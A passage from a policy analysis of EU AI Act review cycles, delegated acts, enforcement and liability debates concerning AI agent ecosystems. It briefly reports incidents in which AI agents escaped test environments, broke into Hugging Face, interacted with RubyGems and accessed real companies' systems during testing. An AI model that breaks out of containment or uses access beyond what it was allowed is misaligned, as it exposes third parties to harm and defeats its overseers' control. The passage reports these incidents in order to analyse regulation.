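| Every year | High-risk uses in Annex III and prohibited practices | Agents in one of the eight existing areas, such as energy |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Area headings in Annex III, transparency duties in Article 50, and supervision | A new area for commerce, or joint supervision of agents from several companies |
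| 2 August 2028 | The AI Office's powers and resources | A power to act on many providers at once |
| 2 August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk | Commitments by the makers of ordinary agents |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it | Duties for groups of agents or for shared data feeds |
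| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement | Failures that no authority was able to deal with |

A review ends with a report to Parliament and the Council and does not itself change the Act. The Commission must then propose amendments "if necessary", and it judges whether they are. If the Commission finds a dangerous use within the eight areas during an annual review, it can add that use by delegated act. A new area, a new prohibition or a duty on groups of agents would need a legislative proposal.

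The annual review can do little about the 20,000 purchasing agents, because buying components falls outside all eight high-risk areas and the Commission does not have to reconsider those areas until 2028. The review of voluntary codes of conduct is the only one specifically about systems that, like these agents, are not high-risk. It could show whether the agents' makers had promised to check prices against a second source, but the promises would still be voluntary.

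No review due before August 2029 specifically covers the compute threshold or the definition of systemic risk, so until then the Commission has no fixed deadline for explaining why it has left the threshold unchanged.

The full review of 2029 is broad enough to consider agent ecosystems as such, but its timing is awkward because European elections are due in mid-2029 and an outgoing Commission may be reporting to a newly convened Parliament. If the Commission proposed a law on 2 August 2029 and it moved as fast as the Omnibus, the law would enter into force around April 2030, and companies would probably get more time after that to comply. The Commission can act earlier, because its duty to propose necessary amendments is not tied to a date.

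### The first annual review

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), dated 20 May, is the first of the annual reviews. It does not mention AI agents.

The Commission drew on three kinds of evidence. It asked national governments for their views through subgroups of the AI Board in May and June 2025. It then held a public consultation until 18 July 2025 and received 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil-society organisations. Finally, it analysed a database of AI incidents.

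Most governments at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the list of prohibitions, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many said the same about Annex III, seven of them in writing. They mainly argued that it was too early to tell, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply, the classification guidelines did not exist, and nobody had practical experience of where the list fell short.

In the public consultation, just over 10% of respondents proposed further prohibitions, and about 20% suggested changes to the high-risk list in Annex III. The Commission describes a substantial number of the others as satisfied with the current lists, but it counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied. A company that answered only the questions about its own product was therefore counted as supporting the current Annex III.

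Two of the suggestions came close to the problem of agents. Several respondents wanted the critical-infrastructure area to cover systems that matter for reliability and continuity as well as safety components, which could have brought in the agents that balance an electricity grid. The Commission replied that it would monitor how widely such systems spread and what harm they cause. One government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the risk well enough, and flagged it for monitoring. The report appeared less than two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

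For the incidents, the Commission used a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Software compiles the database from public sources, mainly news reports. It listed 3,791 incidents between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025, which the Commission sorted as follows:

- Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other laws, such as copyright disputes and breaches of data protection.
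- About 10% involved products covered by Annex I, mostly medical devices and self-driving vehicles.
- Some concerned transparency, such as deepfakes without a label, and some were only hypothetical.
- Around 30%, or roughly 1,140 incidents, were relevant enough for a closer look. About two thirds of these related to the prohibitions and one third to the areas in Annex III.

In its conclusions, the Commission named one potential gap in the law: AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The existing bans on manipulation did not cover them because these systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything. The Commission also listed subjects to watch, including AI companions, debt collection and political disinformation.

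### Risks that have not yet caused harm

The Commission excluded incidents that "present hypothetical risks, without having caused any harm". Elsewhere in the report, it says it looked at damage that had occurred or was reasonably likely to occur. The first description excludes near misses, but the second might include them. If an employee of the price feed noticed the false entry and corrected it an hour before the agents started buying, there would be no damage and probably no news story, so the database would be unlikely to record the event.

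The law does not require an approach this narrow. The test in Article 7 is whether a type of system poses a comparable risk, and the Commission acknowledges in the report that the criteria include potential harm and how likely people are to use the system. It could therefore add a high-risk use before any accident occurs. Its caution is understandable, because a provider would challenge a new use case based on speculation, and harm that has already occurred is the most convincing evidence a regulator can have.

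Past incidents are a reasonable guide to products that cause small harms regularly. Recruitment software that rejects the wrong people does so every week, so after a year there are cases to count. A cascade is rare and does most of its damage at once. If serious buying rushes happened at random about once every five years, a 17-month period like the one the Commission examined would have about a 75% chance of containing none. The record would then most likely show no incidents, even though the danger was real.

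The Commission might overlook the purchasing rush even after it happened. It used six categories: incidents outside the Act's scope, products under Annex I, transparency, hypothetical risks, prohibited practices, and the Annex III areas. The purchasing agents are AI systems within the Act's scope, but they fit none of the other five categories, so an official would probably file the rush under incidents outside the Act's scope. No category covers the duties on GPAI models, so a faulty update that made thousands of agents misread invoices would be classified by the product that failed, which would hide that one model caused all the failures.

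The evidence was also almost a year old when the report appeared. The next review is due in 2026. If the Commission uses the same schedule and cuts off its evidence at the end of May, the review will not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which happened about six weeks later. The Commission has promised to publish the findings once they are final, but has given no date.

The Commission could improve its review method without changing the law, since Article 112(11) only requires the AI Office's methodology to be "objective and participative". Simulations with many agents would be one source of evidence on accidents that have not happened yet. The Commission expects to learn from regulatory sandboxes and says it will also monitor technological developments and emerging risks in the next review. According to Uuk, the AI Office presented an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation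 of AI research at the Advisory Forum's meeting in November 2026. The AI Office therefore already collects broader information than the first review relied on.

### Why the deepfake gap closed so quickly

Parliament approved the new bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material on 16 June 2026, 27 days after the Commission's report. The headline of the European Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), gives the ban on "nudifier" apps the same prominence as the simplification measures. On paper, the review appears to have worked, since the Commission identified a gap and legislators promptly closed it.

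The dates make that unlikely. Parliament adopted its amendments to the Omnibus in March, and negotiators reached a deal in May. The Commission's evidence was also much older. Its incident data ended in May 2025, and consultation respondents had complained about malicious and degrading deepfakes by July 2025.

A scandal explains the bans better than the scheduled review does. In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform. The investigation concerned X's AI tool Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The bans became law about six months later. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union mention the duty to review the prohibitions,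 but they justify the bans by the widespread use of AI systems that generate such material. They write that "nudification" apps had created an urgent need for an explicit ban.

The legislators were also lucky with the timing. The Omnibus was already under negotiation and had to pass before August, when the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun. The legislators could add a ban to that text without a separate proposal, impact assessment or first round of negotiations.

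Agent ecosystems lack most of these advantages. The victims of a sexual deepfake are identifiable people, hardly anyone defends the product, and a ban costs most companies little. The victims of a buying rush would be firms left with excess components, and the remedy would impose costs on thousands of companies that had done nothing wrong. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 were more like the Grok scandal, since they involved well-known companies and made dramatic headlines. But they led first to a debate about whether the existing rules on loss of control were enough, and loss of control is a different problem from agents that do exactly what their owners asked.

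### How a delegated act could fail

To act without waiting for new legislation, the Commission would have to get a delegated act past Parliament and the Council. Under Article 97, as amended by the Omnibus, they have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The act can take effect sooner if both say they will not object. Parliament and the Council cannot amend the text, so an objection to one criterion could block a whole package.

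Article 290 TFEU makes it difficult to object to a delegated act. Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720), so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Council needs a qualified majority, and because it would not be voting on a Commission proposal, the stricter threshold applies: 72% of governments (at least 20 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Eight governments could therefore prevent an objection by doing nothing. New legislation, by contrast, fails unless both institutions actively support it.

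Suppose the Commission adopts an act on 15 February 2027 that makes energy-trading agents a high-risk use, after consulting experts from every member state as Article 97 requires. If it notifies both institutions on the same day, the timetable would be:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | The Commission adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council |
| 15 May 2027 | The period for objections ends, unless either institution extends it |
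| 15 August 2027 | The extended period ends |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin to apply to Annex III uses |

Three and a half to six and a half months before the start date, providers would know for certain that the duties applied. Companies that complained about a lack of time before the Omnibus would complain again, though the Commission could set a later start date for the new use. A change to the designation criteria for GPAI models could take effect sooner, because the duties on those models already apply.

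The power to adopt such acts could also lapse. The delegation for new high-risk uses, the compute threshold and the designation criteria runs until August 2029. The Commission must report on it by about 1 November 2028, and Parliament or the Council has until about 1 May 2029 to oppose its renewal. If neither opposes it, the delegation continues until August 2034. The newer delegations, including the one for removing duplicated duties, started with the Omnibus on 27 July 2026 and run until July 2031. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms the start date.

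A decision against renewing the delegation would end the Commission's power to add high-risk uses and also its duty to look for missing ones every year, because the annual reviews continue only until the end of the delegation period.

If Parliament or the Council revoked the power early, acts already in force would remain valid, including an act on energy-trading agents that took effect in 2027.

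### Enforcement after August 2026

Since it gained its enforcement powers in August, the Commission has mostly argued that it does not need new ones. In September, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of a large training run until they retire the model. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced that she would invite leading AI companies to discuss how to "pace" the technology, but the invitation does not commit anyone to a new rule.

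Google disclosed another incident in September, saying that one of its Gemini models had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

In November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon why the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and wanted to know which incidents had happened in Europe. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and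 that formal investigations were possible.

Her remarks weaken the claim that everything is in place. If the Commission has to learn about incidents from newspapers even when one company controls all the agents, it is unlikely to notice a problem spread across eight providers. The questions may still help bring about an extension later, because answers from companies are better evidence than a database of news reports.

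For now, the people closest to the Act mostly ask for better enforcement. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office could already test models independently, require safeguards and recall dangerous models from the market. He wanted the Commission to give the office the political backing, money and expertise to do so. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a provider can escape a restriction by shutting down one model and switching to another. He wanted regulators to clarify which precautions they can demand, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its provider fixes a safety problem.

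Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was less sure that the powers extend that far. The Act is product legislation, he noted, built around the moment a product goes on the market, and there is no consensus on how it applies to a model that is still being tested. A court ruling against the Commission on this point would be a strong argument for amending the Act, but the amendment would probably deal with testing, not interactions between agents.

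### Parliament and the liability dispute

The incidents revived an argument in Parliament about who pays for damage. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and dropped it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after the agent incidents, including calls for it to cover harm during testing.

At a debate in October, centre-left and Green MEPs demanded new legislation to make developers of AI models liable for damage in the same way as manufacturers of ordinary goods. Centre-right MEPs opposed it and called for less bureaucracy and more private investment, according to a Politico report relayed by the Russian news site 72news. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-chair of the Socialists and Democrats, called dropping the proposed liability directive a big mistake. Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that the Commission had withdrawn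 it because Parliament and national governments could not agree. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the split runs through the groups that normally support von der Leyen.

A liability law would help the 3,000 firms only if they could show who caused their losses. That might be possible if one model misread decimal commas, but it would be very difficult after a rush in which every agent worked as intended. The dispute over liability matters more as a sign of how votes on AI might divide. Members who want model developers to pay for damage would probably support stricter rules on agents, and those who object to the costs would probably resist them.

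On 12 November, Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in European democracy by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The resolution calls for closer scrutiny of AI in elections and public administration, and for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. It also proposes an "AI observatory" within Parliament that would assess the effects of AI laws once they are in force. The resolution does not bind the Commission, but the Commission must take Parliament's positions into account when it reviews the Act. An observatory that studied agent ecosystems could therefore bring them to the Commission's attention, even without a majority for new legislation.

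National governments gave their collective view for the first review in spring 2025, more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face. They considered changes premature but did not reject them on principle. The objection about timing weakens once companies have been subject to the high-risk duties for a year or two, so an act on energy-trading agents might face less opposition in the Council in 2029 than in 2027.

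### The plans for 2027

The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, mentions "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" in its opening paragraph, alongside Russian attacks and wildfires. The measures that follow have other aims. The Commission plans to promote AI in five industrial sectors, review its targets for digital technology and look for more rules to simplify.

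Ten of the 23 new initiatives in the Commission's 2027 programme have simplification as a main goal, according to Ekonomist's *AB'nin 2027 öncelikleri rekabetçilik ve enerji fiyatları olacak*. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that the Commission could still add other initiatives if necessary. Daily Baltic's *Commission scales back 2027 legislative plans* (2026) describes a smaller agenda than before, in which the Commission gives priority to laws that Parliament and the Council are already negotiating.

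In her annual report, Virkkunen also says she wants to continue the "deep cleaning" of EU digital law, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*. Since November 2025, the Commission has been running a wider "digital fitness check" of how EU digital laws work together. Such a check can reveal gaps as well as duplication, but the Commission began it as part of its effort to reduce burdens.

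The Commission plans a package on digital transformation, simplification and copyright for the second quarter of 2027, according to Update EU's *EU slibuje méně regulací, přesto chystá nové návrhy*. This would be bad timing for an act adopted in February 2027, because Parliament and the Council would be deciding whether to object to new duties for agents while the Commission was asking them to reduce duties for everyone else. However, if the package included amendments to the AI Act, members of Parliament could try to add rules on agents to it, much as the deepfake bans became part of the Omnibus.

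A week after the work programme, the Commission proposed a consumer protection law, the Digital Fairness Act, which shows that it is willing to propose new rules on agents in some settings. The law would let shoppers decide how freely an AI agent may spend their money. They would also have to approve individual purchases when the company behind the agent is paid to propose the deal, according to PYMNTS's *EU Targets AI Shopping Agents in Digital Consumer Overhaul*. These rules would cover what an agent buys, not just the model it runs on, so they come closer to the purchasing case than anything in the AI Act.

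The proposal would not help the 3,000 firms, because they are not consumers. Even among household shopping agents, the approval rule would slow a buying rush only where somebody paid for the recommendation. But the proposal suggests that the Commission will sometimes add duties despite its reluctance, and that it finds new rules on agents easier to justify when they protect shoppers' money than when they protect market stability.

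### Pressure from companies and from abroad

Businesses are still asking for relief after the Omnibus. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' organisation, emphasises in *EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området* that the new work programme keeps simplification and competitiveness high on the agenda. Some scholars also think the Omnibus did too little. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only bought time with changes that were "more cosmetic than real".

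Anyone who shares this view would see adding a high-risk use as a step backwards. The objection is weaker against counting the businesses that depend on a GPAI model, because that change would affect a few model providers and create no paperwork for firms that use agents.

Most of those providers are American, however, and Help Net Security expects that enforcing the existing rules could worsen an already tense relationship between the Commission and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A new criterion that led the Commission to designate more American models would add to the tension. Uuk reports that the Commission also hopes for a global agreement on AI after the American midterm elections. It may prefer not to start a dispute over designations while negotiating that agreement.

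### Whether an extension would be blocked

The voting thresholds for an objection favour the Commission. In Parliament, the centre-right European People's Party holds about a quarter of the seats, so even with every liberal on its side it would fall well short of the 361 votes needed to object. An objection would therefore depend on the groups to its right. As a rough guide, opponents of a delegated act would need 228 more votes than were cast against the resolution of 12 November, which was about a different subject. In the Council, 20 governments would have to vote against the act, not just call it premature.

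The best argument that an objection could succeed is the lack of standards, which both institutions accepted as a reason for delay in the Omnibus. There are also no standards for testing how energy-trading agents behave together, so members who voted for the delay could object to the new use on the same grounds without appearing careless about safety. Opponents could also object on legal grounds, without having to argue about the risk, if an act relied on a disputed reading of the Commission's powers, for example by designating models by market share.

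A narrow act with a long transition period would therefore probably survive, but the Commission is less likely to propose one soon. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* lists the Commission's priorities for 2026 as procedural rules for GPAI models, regulatory sandboxes and the AI Office's role in market surveillance. The delegated acts that remove duplicated duties, due by August 2027, will occupy some of the same officials. The Commission also consults national experts before it adopts a delegated act, so it can drop an unpopular draft long before Parliament or the Council has to vote on it.
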